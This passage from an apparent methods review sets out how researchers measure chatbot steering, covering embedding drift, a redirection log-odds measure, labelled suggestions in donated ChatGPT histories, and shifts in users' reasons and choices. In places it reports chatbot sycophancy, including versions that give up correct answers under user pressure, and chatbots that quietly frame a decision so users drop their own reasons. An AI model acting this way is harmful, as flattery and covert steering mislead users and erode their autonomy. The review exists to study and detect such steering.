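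Distance also rises when a conversation goes into useful detail. The woman needs to know what service charges are to compare buying with renting, but a message asking about them may be as far from her stated question as one about brokers. In *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (2026), ordinary turns had an average distance of 0.698 from the first two turns of their own dialogue, while irrelevant turns that the researchers had inserted averaged 0.879. If you picked one turn of each kind at random, the irrelevant one would be further away about 83% of the time. Useful and distracting mortgage questions would probably be harder to tell apart by distance, because both are much closer to the subject of housing than irrelevant text is.

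Human ratings can show whether this is a serious problem in a particular study. Raters read the stated question and a sample of messages, without seeing the distances, and mark whether each message helps to answer the question. If helpful and unhelpful messages are equally far from the question, the distance measures something other than lost focus. The ratings also need checking, since Viranda and colleagues found only weak agreement between human and model labels of drift.

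The length of a message affects its embedding, whatever the message is about. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 long Reddit comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. They then measured the average cosine between comments at each length, using three embedding models:

| Embedding model | Cosine at 10 words | Cosine at 150 words | Random pairs of comments |
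|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.924 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.520 |
| mpnet | Between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths | Between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths | 0.111 |

The last column also shows that a distance means little unless you know which embedding model produced it. The fourth message in the worked example was 0.48 from the question. With BGE, two random Reddit comments are also 0.48 apart on average. With mpnet, random comments are 0.89 apart, so 0.48 would suggest closely related texts. With DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, random comments are less than 0.08 apart.

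An earlier study by Liu suggested that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' had changed much less. This result was misleading because it largely reflected comment length. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, when their length levelled off. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, they still found 81% of the difference between the two groups.

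Users' messages may shorten in the same way as a chat goes on. A user who starts with "Should I buy a flat or keep renting?" might write "Fixed, I think" a few turns later. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem if the steering changes message length. For example, ending a chatbot's reply with a question makes the reply longer and invites a short answer. Researchers can adapt Liu and Shu's check by swapping each message for one of similar length from an unrelated conversation and recalculating the curves. If the difference between arms remains, length probably explains it. Researchers can also compare only messages of similar length.

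Some corrections create new errors. A common one subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescales the results to equal length. Liu and Shu applied it to an earlier experiment in which writers who saw an AI-generated idea produced stories more like one another's. With all three embedding models, these stories measured as more alike before the correction and less alike after it. Reporting results from several embedding models without this correction is safer.

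### Calibrating the distance and testing the trend

A researcher can find out what counts as a large distance by rewording the stated question without changing its meaning and measuring how far the paraphrases are from the original. In *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026), short phrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.861 with their paraphrases and 0.654 with unrelated phrases. If distance is one minus the cosine similarity, the average distance was about 0.14 for paraphrases and only about 0.35 for unrelated phrases.

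Paraphrases also vary in how far they move a text's embedding. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had people rate how faithfully a language model had rewritten texts, and compared the ratings with the embedding distance between each text and its rewrite. For most kinds of rewriting, the correlation was only about −0.20, and even rewrites that people judged faithful could move the embedding a long way. A study therefore needs several paraphrases of each question.

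If p is the average distance to paraphrases, u the average distance to questions on unrelated subjects, and d the distance of a message, then

relative drift = (d − p) / (u − p)

With p = 0.08 and u = 0.80, the final message in the worked example has a relative drift of (0.55 − 0.08)/(0.80 − 0.08) = 0.65, about two thirds of the way from a paraphrase to an unrelated question. Yu and colleagues warn against comparing raw cosines from different samples. This rescaling makes such comparisons somewhat safer.

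They also checked that their measure responded to real conversations, and two of their checks suit chat studies. In the first, they paired each person's turns with those of someone else's spouse, expecting the similarity to fall. The equivalent in a chat study is to measure each conversation's distance from another participant's question, which should be greater than its distance from the user's own question. In the second, they shuffled the order of the turns 1,000 times and compared the real conversation with the shuffled versions.

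Shuffling the order of the messages can test the slope but not the mean, which is the same in any order. In the worked example, the distance rises at every turn, so no other order gives as steep an upward slope. Five messages have 120 possible orders, so the chance of getting a slope that steep by shuffling is 1/120, or about 0.008.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because each message follows from the one before and even aimless talk tends to end up some way from where it began. *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, a *random walk*, in which every step starts from the last position but goes in a random direction. A conversation that moves more consistently in one direction than a random walk is better evidence of a trend.

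The links between turns also mean that 100 conversations of ten turns don't amount to 1,000 independent observations. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) analysed 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Measures of distance from the conversation's opening frame had an average correlation of 0.41 between one turn and the next. Of 65 associations that were statistically significant when every turn counted separately, 30 were no longer significant after Schessl allowed for this dependence, partly by resampling whole conversations. One person supplied 79% of the data, so the proportion may be quite different in other datasets. In a randomised study, the simplest precaution is to calculate one summary per participant, such as the mean distance or its slope across turns, and compare the average summary between arms.

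If a difference between arms remains after these checks, it is evidence that one version of the chatbot caused more drift than the other. A single conversation's curve can't show whether the user or the chatbot caused the movement. One conversation that Gooding and Grefenstette print was meant to be about what the user was watching on television. After the assistant repeatedly failed to identify the episode, the user said "let's talk about something else" and showed it something they had bought. The assistant's next replies were far from the original goal because it had followed the user's change of subject.

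## Telling who changed the direction

Distance curves don't show who proposed a change of direction, so a researcher has to look at what one speaker proposed and whether the other went along with it. In their feminism experiment, Frantzi and colleagues also coded the techniques used in the conversations. The odds of a technique they call "pivoting" were about 4.5 times as high in the "too far" conversations, which drifted most, as in the "not far enough" ones.

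### The redirection measure

*Taking a turn for the better* (Nguyen, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of redirection for text-based therapy on the online platform Talkspace. It estimates how much less likely a reply would have been if the previous speaker had not tried to change the conversation's direction, so it captures both the attempt and whether the other speaker followed.

Applied to a chatbot, the calculation uses four messages in a row: the chatbot's previous message, the user's answer to it, the chatbot's latest message and the user's reply. A language model estimates two probabilities:

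- P is the probability of the user's reply, given her earlier answer and the chatbot's latest message.
- Q is the probability of the same reply if the chatbot had instead repeated its previous message.

The redirection of the chatbot's latest message is the log-odds ratio

R = ln [ (P / (1 − P)) / (Q / (1 − Q)) ]

For example, the chatbot asks the woman with the flat how large a deposit she has, and she tells it. It then asks whether she wants a fixed or a variable rate, and she writes "Fixed, I think." If that reply has a probability of 0.6 after the question about rates and 0.1 after a repeated question about the deposit, the odds are 1.5 and 0.11, their ratio is 13.5, and R is about 2.6. If she had written "Would renting be cheaper?", which is about equally likely after either question, R would be close to zero. Swapping the roles measures how much her own messages redirect the chatbot.

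Real probabilities are far lower than these, because any exact wording of a whole reply is very unlikely. When P and Q are tiny, 1 − P and 1 − Q are both almost 1, so R is nearly ln(P/Q).

Nguyen and colleagues also calculate each speaker's share of the redirection. If b is the average R of the chatbot's messages and u the average for the user's, then

chatbot's share = eᵇ / (eᵇ + eᵘ)

With averages of 2.6 and 1.2, the chatbot's share is 13.5/(13.5 + 3.3) = 0.80. The share depends only on the difference between the averages, so averages of 1.4 and 0 would also give 0.80. A study should report the averages as well, since a large share of very little redirection may not mean much.

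### Orientation, similarity difference and uptake

Three other measures capture parts of redirection. Nguyen and colleagues give examples from therapy, which they paraphrased for privacy, where each of them disagrees with R:

| Measure | What it measures | Example of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Whether a message tries to move the conversation forward to something new, whatever the reply | A therapist asks whom the patient will talk to first, and the patient ignores the question. Orientation is high, redirection low. |
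| Similarity difference | How much closer in meaning the reply is to the latest message than to the same speaker's previous one | A therapist suggests sitting with one's feelings, and the patient answers, "Okay, I'll meditate on that." Similarity difference is low, redirection high. |
| Uptake | How much the reply depends on the latest message, without comparing it with the earlier direction | A patient is glad to have someone to vent to, and the therapist again encourages venting. Uptake is high, redirection low. |

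Orientation is still useful alongside R because it measures attempts to change the subject, whether or not they succeed. Nguyen and colleagues compared 817 patients who eventually left their therapist and said they were dissatisfied with 817 who had not asked to leave. In the first three sessions, the dissatisfied patients' messages had an average redirection of 6.06, against 6.91 in the comparison group. Orientation did not differ between the groups, which suggests that the dissatisfied patients tried to change the subject about as much but their therapists went along with it less. A study of chatbots could use both measures to see whether a chatbot keeps discussing mortgages when the user tries to return to renting.

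### How well the measure works

To test the measure against human judgement, Nguyen and colleagues took the messages with the highest and lowest R from each of ten therapies. One of the researchers read each pair in context and chose the message that redirected the conversation more, without knowing which measure had been used to select the pair. The researcher's choices matched R in all ten pairs. In separate sets of ten pairs selected using other measures, the choices matched similarity difference in eight, orientation in five and uptake in four.

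A rater who guessed would match all ten pairs about once in 1,000 tries, so R captures something this rater recognised. But ten pairs are too few to show that R is better than similarity difference, since a gap of 10 to 8 could easily arise by chance. The pairs were also extreme cases, and a study of steering needs to classify ordinary messages too. There was only one rater because privacy rules limited who could read the therapy messages.

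Another check was to shuffle the messages within each session. Average redirection was 6.40 in the real sessions and −0.025 in the shuffled ones, so the measure depends on the order of the conversation, as it should. An average of 6.40 means that the odds of a given reply were typically about 600 times higher after the actual message than after a repetition of the previous one.

The shuffle check is less helpful for ruling out effects of message length. Both patients and therapists redirected less in the last five sessions of a therapy than in the first five, but their messages also became shorter. A longer reply has more words that can differ in probability, so shorter replies could lower R by themselves. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the trend disappeared after shuffling, but it would have disappeared even if length had caused it, because shuffled messages have an average R of about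 zero whatever their length.

### Adapting the measure to chatbots

Message length is a bigger problem with chatbots, because R for a user's message depends on the chatbot's reply to it. The chatbot's longer replies could inflate the user's R and make the user appear to control the conversation. Dividing the difference in log probability by the number of words in the reply would reduce this problem, but this version of R would need its own validation.

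The language model that estimates the probabilities also needs retraining on chatbot conversations. Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs on 8,000 therapy conversations, which rarely cover some topics people raise with chatbots, such as mortgage rates. One of the two speakers in a chatbot study is itself a language model, and its replies may be easier to predict than a person's, which could distort the comparison between speakers.

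Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, applied a related method to conversations with language models. They analysed 87 stories, each by one person and one of four models taking ten turns each. They measured how much the story so far helped to predict each contribution, and how much each contribution helped to predict the partner's next one. The results are in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

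| | The person's contributions | The model's contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the story so far in predicting them | 1.42 | 2.08 |
| Help they gave in predicting the partner's next contribution | 1.03 | 0.68 |

People therefore introduced more new material, and the models followed people more than people followed the models. But the measure of predictability also came from a language model, and it may not match what a reader would find surprising. The study had no pairs of human writers for comparison. The models were told to continue a story from where their partner left off, so the result may not apply to an assistant that ends its replies with questions.

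A better validation would use a chatbot whose attempts to redirect are known. Day, the chatbot in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, was sometimes told to stay on a subject and keep probing even if the user tried to deflect. At other times it was told to get bored and switch topics, and in one conversation it said it was bored with "heavy stuff" and asked about life in South Dakota instead. If R works for chatbots, Day's messages should score higher when it was told to switch topics, as long as users go along with the changes. Several raters should also judge a random sample of messages, including ones with middling scores.

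Even a valid measure of redirection would miss some steering. R compares each message with the same speaker's previous one, so a chatbot that argues for buying in every reply may have a high R only the first time. A high R also doesn't show that the new direction is away from the stated question, so researchers need the distance or goal fidelity score to check that. The last message in a conversation has no R because nobody replied to it.

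R also does not show what users would have done without the chatbot's closing question. To find out, a researcher could remove that question from randomly chosen replies and measure how often users raise its subject anyway.

The chatbot's message may in turn be a response to something the user did earlier. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), adults solved board game puzzles with an AI coach that could explain the position or just give the next move. The kind of help they received was related to how they talked to the coach, such as whether they thought aloud or asked for the answer. Researchers who measure one exchange at a time can therefore attribute to the coach a direction that the player had asked for.

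### Labelling suggestions in donated conversations

A simpler approach is to label each suggestion the chatbot makes and what the user does next. Karnam and colleagues did this with the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Each donor had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The dataset contains about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026, and the analysis covers about 756,000 of the turns.

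GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the labelling. For each turn it read the chatbot's message and the user's reply, along with a statement that the user had accepted the proposed follow-up or supplied the requested information. It then judged whether the exchange supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither:

| Label | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Suggestion followed | 18.3% |
| Suggestion not followed | 24.6% |
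| No suggestion | 57.1% |

Users thus followed about 43% of the suggestions. Followed suggestions were least common when people treated ChatGPT as an advisor, as the woman with the flat probably would. They appeared in 25.3% of those conversations, compared with 34.4% when people used it as an assistant and 42.3% when they treated it as a companion.

The share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards. Karnam and colleagues attribute this to newer models making more suggestions and users being more willing to follow them. Longer conversations may also have contributed, because one followed suggestion is enough for a conversation to count. If users had an 18.3% chance of following a suggestion at every turn, 33% of conversations with two turns would count, and 70% of those with six.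 Conversations with followed suggestions were longer, but this is weak evidence that suggestions prolong conversations, because longer conversations give users more chances to follow one.

Only closing questions and requests count as suggestions, so a turn labeled "no suggestion" can still contain framing, such as describing buying as an investment and renting as a cost. Raters using this label can also miss omissions. If the chatbot never mentions renting again after its first reply and asks no closing questions, they label every turn "no suggestion". Raters can detect omissions by comparing each reply with the list of parts in the stated question.

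The label for followed suggestions is also broad. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used finer labels for 395 proposals that chatbots made in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Those proposals were about how the chatbot itself would proceed, so the paper's percentages may not hold for closing questions.

| User's response to the proposal | Share |
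|---|---|
| Carries on with it without saying yes | 41.3% |
| Neither acknowledges it nor builds on it | 24.3% |
| Changes it | 21.5% |
| Explicitly accepts it | 7.3% |
| Rejects it | 3.5% |
| Accepts it within limits | 2.0% |

People rarely said yes or no to these proposals to change direction. About 9% would count as the user's choice if a study required explicit agreement, and about 51% would if carrying on also counted as agreement. A study that reports only one of these figures could make users seem either very independent or very compliant.

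### How far to trust a language model's labels

In the study of donated histories, two researchers checked GPT-4o's labels by labelling a random sample of 262 turns from 50 conversations themselves, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well on steering (kappa 0.834). GPT-4o matched the final human labels 75% of the time.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement and accuracy does not, so similar values don't mean similar performance. Karnam and colleagues conclude that people found the work almost as hard as the model did, because people's kappa and the model's accuracy were similar across the labelling tasks. Labelling every turn "no suggestion" would be right about 57% of the time. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the model's 75% accuracy would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.57, and the two people would have agreed on about 90% of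 turns.

Errors also build up when a single turn decides the label for a whole conversation. If the model wrongly marks 5% of turns as "suggestion followed", a six-turn conversation with no followed suggestions has a 26% chance of being counted as having one. Such errors could not easily explain a rise from 11% to almost 50% unless they became much more common over time, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

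*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which language models matched or outperformed paid human labellers on fairly objective tasks, including judging whether one text supports another. The models have struggled where the right label depends on subtle context. Whether a user answered a question is a more objective judgment than whether she agreed to stop considering renting, which depends more on context.

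Even accurate labels can lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from social science. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the results with those from human labels. The best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Better models made fewer errors, so current ones may do better. However, the risk was unrelated to how well human labellers agreed. The high kappa for the steering labels is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels would support the right conclusion.

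Baumann and colleagues also showed that a researcher could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no true effect, just by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. A study of steering should therefore fix the model and the prompt before anyone sees the results.

Human labels alone gave the best protection against false findings. With 100 of them, about 10% of the hypotheses with no real effect appeared significant, compared with 30 to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false findings, but they could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A small human sample can also miss real effects. With 50 turns from each arm and users following suggestions in about 30% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 18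 percentage points either way.

Labels should be equally accurate in both arms being compared. If the labeling model misses the same share of the suggestions users followed in each arm, the difference between arms will usually look smaller than it is. If the model labels short answers as agreement, and users give one chatbot more short answers, the results can show a difference that doesn't exist. Researchers can check whether accuracy differs by having people label a random sample from each arm and comparing the model's errors.

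### Redirection that helps the user

Many redirections are useful, such as a health chatbot's clarifying questions. In Sayres and colleagues' largest study, the chatbot built to ask for context asked a clarifying question in its first reply in 87.7% of conversations, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary chatbot. Users often answered these questions, so a measure of redirection would probably attribute a larger share of redirections to this chatbot. With the ordinary chatbot, users more often asked for more detail or changed the subject themselves.

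Participants still thought the chatbot that asked more questions understood their goals better, and they rated it more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference about which had helped them achieve their goal or which they would use next time. The study measured their opinions, not whether they got better answers.

The extra questions seem to have been most useful when people wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. Those conversations averaged 4.96 turns with the context-seeking chatbot and 3.29 with the ordinary one. For other health questions, the averages were 3.43 and 4.44 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with symptoms may not know which details matter, so a chatbot that asks about them can answer the original question better than one that waits for people to mention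 them.

In an earlier study by the same team, a chatbot changed the direction of a conversation by asking questions. A man had asked only for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting. The chatbot asked whether he had had a recent blood test, and he gave a count of 642,000. It told him this was above normal and asked about infections, other conditions and medicines, and he answered. Most of the conversation was about his result, which he had not mentioned in his first message.

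He had come to the study with a blood condition he wanted to discuss, so the chatbot's questions probably brought the conversation closer to what he needed. A distance measure would still show drift if his written question was only about the normal range. The chatbot's questions also led to a mistake. When he said that his count had been 425,000 at his last appointment, the chatbot concluded that it was rising, and he had to explain that it had fallen from 642,000.

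## Measuring changes in the user's reasoning and choices

Redirecting a conversation need not change what the user thinks. Researchers can measure her thinking in several ways, listed here from the shallowest to the deepest:

| Measure | In the flat-or-rent example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude scale | She rates her leaning towards buying | New reasons behind the same rating |
| Choice with real stakes | She books a viewing or renews her lease | Changes too small to alter the choice |
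| Reasons | She lists what matters to her decision | Reasons she doesn't think to write down |
| Options | She lists what she might still do | How seriously she takes each one |
| Later reasoning | She works through a similar decision without the chatbot | Effects that fade before the test |

### Attitude scales

Ratings are easy to collect, but the way researchers summarise them can hide steering. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 US adults and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. Participants rated their agreement and then spent at least ten minutes engaging with the opposing case. One group read a static statement and could search the web. The other two groups debated with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the participant's view. In one of these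 groups, GPT-4o also received the participant's demographic details, self-description and earlier opinions.

Participants then rated their agreement again. To find out where the chatbot had ended up, the researchers gave the model the transcript and had it rate its own agreement. The average changes, on a 5-point scale, were:

| Arm | Change in the person's rating | Change in the chatbot's rating |
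|---|---|---|
| Static text | 0.75 | None possible |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People's opinions changed only slightly more after a debate than after reading a text, but the chatbot's position moved much closer to that of the person it was supposed to oppose. With the standard chatbot, the average gap between their positions fell from 3.46 points to 1.71.

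The estimated effect of the standard chatbot on people was 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.46, so the study can't rule out an effect of around 0.4 SD. The static text also argued against the participant, so the comparison doesn't show how much either one influenced people compared with no argument.

These figures also don't show direction, because Jiang and colleagues averaged the size of each change, |after − before|. If one person moves 2 points towards the chatbot's view and another moves 2 points away from it, the average size is 2 but the average signed change is 0. Steering moves people in a particular direction, so a study needs to measure the signed change, with movement towards the answer the chatbot favours counted as positive.

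Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, report both kinds of figure. They studied *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users. Two hundred people each discussed three policy statements, such as "A four-day workweek should become the standard", with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one was told to be strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain also tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

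| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions that changed the opinion rating | Discussions that lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, but the objective version moved them 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the statements than the version with no special instructions did (interval 0.16 to 0.56). Counting changed opinions alone would have missed this shift. The evidence on confidence is weaker, because the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing several outcomes.

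People liked the objective version least. On 5-point scales, they rated it 3.66 for respect and 3.73 for trust, while the strongly sycophantic version got 4.47 for respect and the version without special instructions got 4.26 for trust. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions. Users' approval is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they think or produce. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so the low ratings may reflect either.

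A private rating after the chat is better evidence of what someone has concluded than what they say during it, because people may concede a point out of politeness or later think better of it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) used the conversation logs of 83 people to identify changes of opinion. It found them in 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them and 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. Jiang and colleagues found that people's stances shifted most often early in the conversation, even though their final ratings had barely moved.

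Comparing ratings before and after the chat can even misidentify which chatbot changed people's views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with a chatbot that argued for a cut, one that argued for an increase, or a neutral one. Average support for spending changed by −0.44, +0.18 and −0.25 points respectively on an 8-point scale, and only the first change was significant. But support also fell in the neutral group. Compared with that group, the chatbot arguing for an increase had a significant effect (0.43 points), while the one arguing for a cut did not (0.19 points).

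### Choices with real stakes

Participants can change a rating without any consequences, so the woman with the flat might rate herself as leaning towards buying and still renew her lease. To measure behaviour as well as beliefs, as Akbulut and colleagues did, a researcher can offer participants something of value that depends on their choice, such as a free session with either a mortgage adviser or a tenants' adviser, or can ask a month later whether they have booked any viewings.

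Choices can miss changes in what users think, because someone whose leaning towards buying rises from 20 to 45 out of 100 will probably still rent. Measuring choices also requires larger samples. If 58 of 100 people choose the mortgage adviser in one arm and 50 of 100 in the other, the difference of 8 percentage points has a confidence interval of about 14 points either way.

### Where the user's reasons came from

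A list of reasons shows what a rating or choice rests on. A researcher can trace the reasons in three steps:

1. The user lists her reasons before the chat and again afterwards, without seeing the first list.
2. Raters match reasons that mean the same thing across the two lists.
3. They search the transcript for the first mention of each new reason and note who made it.

A reason is the user's *own* if it was on her first list or if she raised it before the chatbot did. It is *introduced by the chatbot* if the chatbot raised it first and it appears on her second list. It is *dropped* if it appears only on her first list. For the flat example, the result might be:

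| Reason | First list | First raised in the chat by | Second list | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents keep rising | Yes | Nobody | Yes | Own, kept |
| She may move for work in three years | Yes | Nobody | No | Dropped |
| Renting keeps her savings free | Yes | Nobody | No | Dropped |
| A fixed rate makes payments predictable | No | Chatbot | Yes | Introduced by the chatbot |
| Repaying early saves interest | No | Chatbot | Yes | Introduced by the chatbot |
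| She could take in a lodger | No | Her | Yes | Own, new |

The chatbot introduced 2 of the user's 4 final reasons, and she dropped 2 of her 3 original ones. Both dropped reasons favoured renting, and all 4 final reasons favoured buying.

Some of these codes are uncertain. The chatbot's questions about her income may have given her the idea of a lodger. She may also have left out the possible move because she was tired of writing. To check, the researcher can show her the first list after she finishes the second and ask which reasons still matter. Showing it earlier would remind her of the reasons.

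A fixed list of reasons avoids the problem of forgetting, but it can suggest reasons that people would never have thought of. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reproduces the survey for the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from research on public deliberation. Respondents rate their agreement with a set of considerations and rank the options, both before and after a discussion. The respondents in that study were AI agents, and the second survey included their earlier answers, which would encourage human respondents to stay consistent.

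Raters should use the transcript to determine where users' reasons came from, because asking users is unreliable. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people were worse at remembering where ideas had come from when they had worked with an AI than when they had worked alone, and they overestimated how well they remembered.

A transcript can't prove that a user got a reason from the chatbot, because she might have thought of it anyway. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) give this warning about their own experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to play city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. Everyone wrote an essay using the same seven documents, so the researchers could use a checklist of all the valid arguments. A language model marked which arguments appeared in each essay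 and in the chatbot's replies. It agreed with a human rater on 94.7% of the marks for essays, with an average kappa of 0.76.

A control arm shows how common a reason is without the chatbot. If 60% of people who used the mortgage chatbot list predictable payments and 45% of the control arm do, the chatbot added that reason for about 15 people in every 100, though nobody can say which 15. Delaying access to the chatbot also helps, because it shows which reasons people had already written down. Zhi and colleagues gave some participants the chatbot only for the last 10 of their 30 minutes and saved each essay just before access began. Eight of these 48 people had argued only against the offer before access and then added an average of 2.2 arguments in its favour, all of which the chatbot had also given them.

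Counting only the user's arguments that the chatbot did not make can be misleading, because the more arguments a chatbot makes, the fewer are left for the user to make first. Zhi and colleagues found that people who started alone wrote roughly two more such arguments when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, while people who had the chatbot from the start wrote almost no more. Early access may have limited people's own thinking, as they suggest, but the way arguments were counted may also have contributed to this difference. When the chatbot was available throughout the 30 minutes, its replies contained an average of 6.7 valid arguments, whereas people without a chatbot had every argument counted as their own. The total number of arguments avoids this problem and differed less between the groups. It was 4.4 with the chatbot throughout and 5.1 without it, which was not a significant difference.

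### Changed reasoning behind an unchanged opinion

Suppose the woman rated her leaning towards buying at 60 both before and after the chat, while her reasons changed as in the table. The scale shows no effect, but she would now respond differently to news. If her employer confirmed the move, she might not connect it with the flat, although the move had been one of her main reasons for renting. A rise in mortgage rates would matter more to her than before.

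Wise and colleagues looked for such changes by coding the values in people's written explanations before and after the chat. Before the chat, one participant chose 5 on the 8-point scale and explained that the country could not afford to do more but that cuts would be unwise with so many conflicts under way. After talking to the chatbot that argued for an increase, the participant reported no change of mind but wrote that the discussion had "crystalized my thinking" about limited investment in technologies such as cyber warfare, alongside diplomacy.

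The researchers coded the same values before and after, including innovation, and classed this as resistance to the chatbot. But the earlier explanation, as quoted, mentions neither technology nor diplomacy, so another rater could fairly code technology and diplomacy as new. The researchers also count 36 liberals whose views hardened against the chatbot, but their figures for the separate chatbots add up to 43. A study that relies on such coding needs written rules and a second rater.

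The options a user still considers can change in the same way. Before the chat, the woman might list buying now, renting for another year and moving in with a friend. Afterwards, she might list four mortgages from different lenders. She now has more options, but all are ways of buying, so raters should group similar options before counting them. Losing an option isn't always a problem, since she may have learned that she can't afford it.

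### Reasoning later without the chatbot

The deepest test is whether people reason differently once the chatbot is gone. Li and colleagues had 139 adults solve a Connect Four puzzle with an AI coach and then a similar one alone. In a second study, 111 people played one Othello endgame with the coach and then two alone, while another 100 played all three alone. In Othello, the player with the most of the 64 discs wins. The researchers gave the coach the best move each time to keep the quality of its advice as consistent as possible.

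People who played with the coach finished the first Othello game with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those playing alone. In the later games, the difference was only 0.25 discs (interval −0.58 to 1.09). The coached group still rated their success in those games higher than the other group did, so self-ratings alone would have suggested a benefit that the disc counts didn't show.

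How people had talked to the coach was related to how well they played. The figures are rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Share of a person's messages | Discs with the coach | Discs later, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their own thinking | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the next move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who did better with the coach tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). One participant asked the coach "where?!" and then "now?" four times, narrowly won with 33 discs, and averaged 24 without the coach. Another, who found the coach unhelpful, asked it about general principles, lost badly with 19 discs, and then averaged 36 without it.

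These correlations don't show that explaining one's thinking improves later play, because people who do it may also pay more attention to the board. Li and colleagues controlled for players' skill before the coaching began and the relationship remained, but their measures of skill barely predicted performance even among people who played alone. Testing whether explaining causes better play would require randomly assigning some people to explain their thinking.

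Unlike a puzzle, the decision about the flat may not have a right answer, so a researcher could instead give the woman a new case two weeks later, such as a friend who has a smaller deposit and expects to move in two years. If she compares lenders and never asks about the move, she may have applied the chatbot's framing to the new case. Comparing the considerations people raise in each arm would show whether the chatbot caused this. A chatbot can change someone's opinion without changing how they approach new cases. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at recognising it.

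### DeliberationBench and the case for judging the process

A researcher who finds that a chatbot moved people 8 points towards buying usually doesn't know whether they should buy. The researcher can instead judge how their views changed, rather than the direction of the change.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, take the *deliberative poll* as their standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. Hewitt and colleagues give three arguments for using it:

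- People who disagree about a policy can still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.
- Participants learn facts and hear views that they would otherwise miss.
- They change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept, which respects their autonomy.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans rate some of the proposals from 0 to 10, talk to one of six chatbots, and rate the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the chatbot, and the rest, as a control, discussed travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll.

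Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy chats. This relationship was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but the travel chats showed no such relationship. The six chatbots did not differ reliably in their effects, although people found some much more enjoyable and accurate than others.

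Disagreement fell in the polls but not after the chats. The SD of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, although that rise was not clearly larger than in the control arm (p = 0.07). The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chats left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than political opponents would, but they did not test this.

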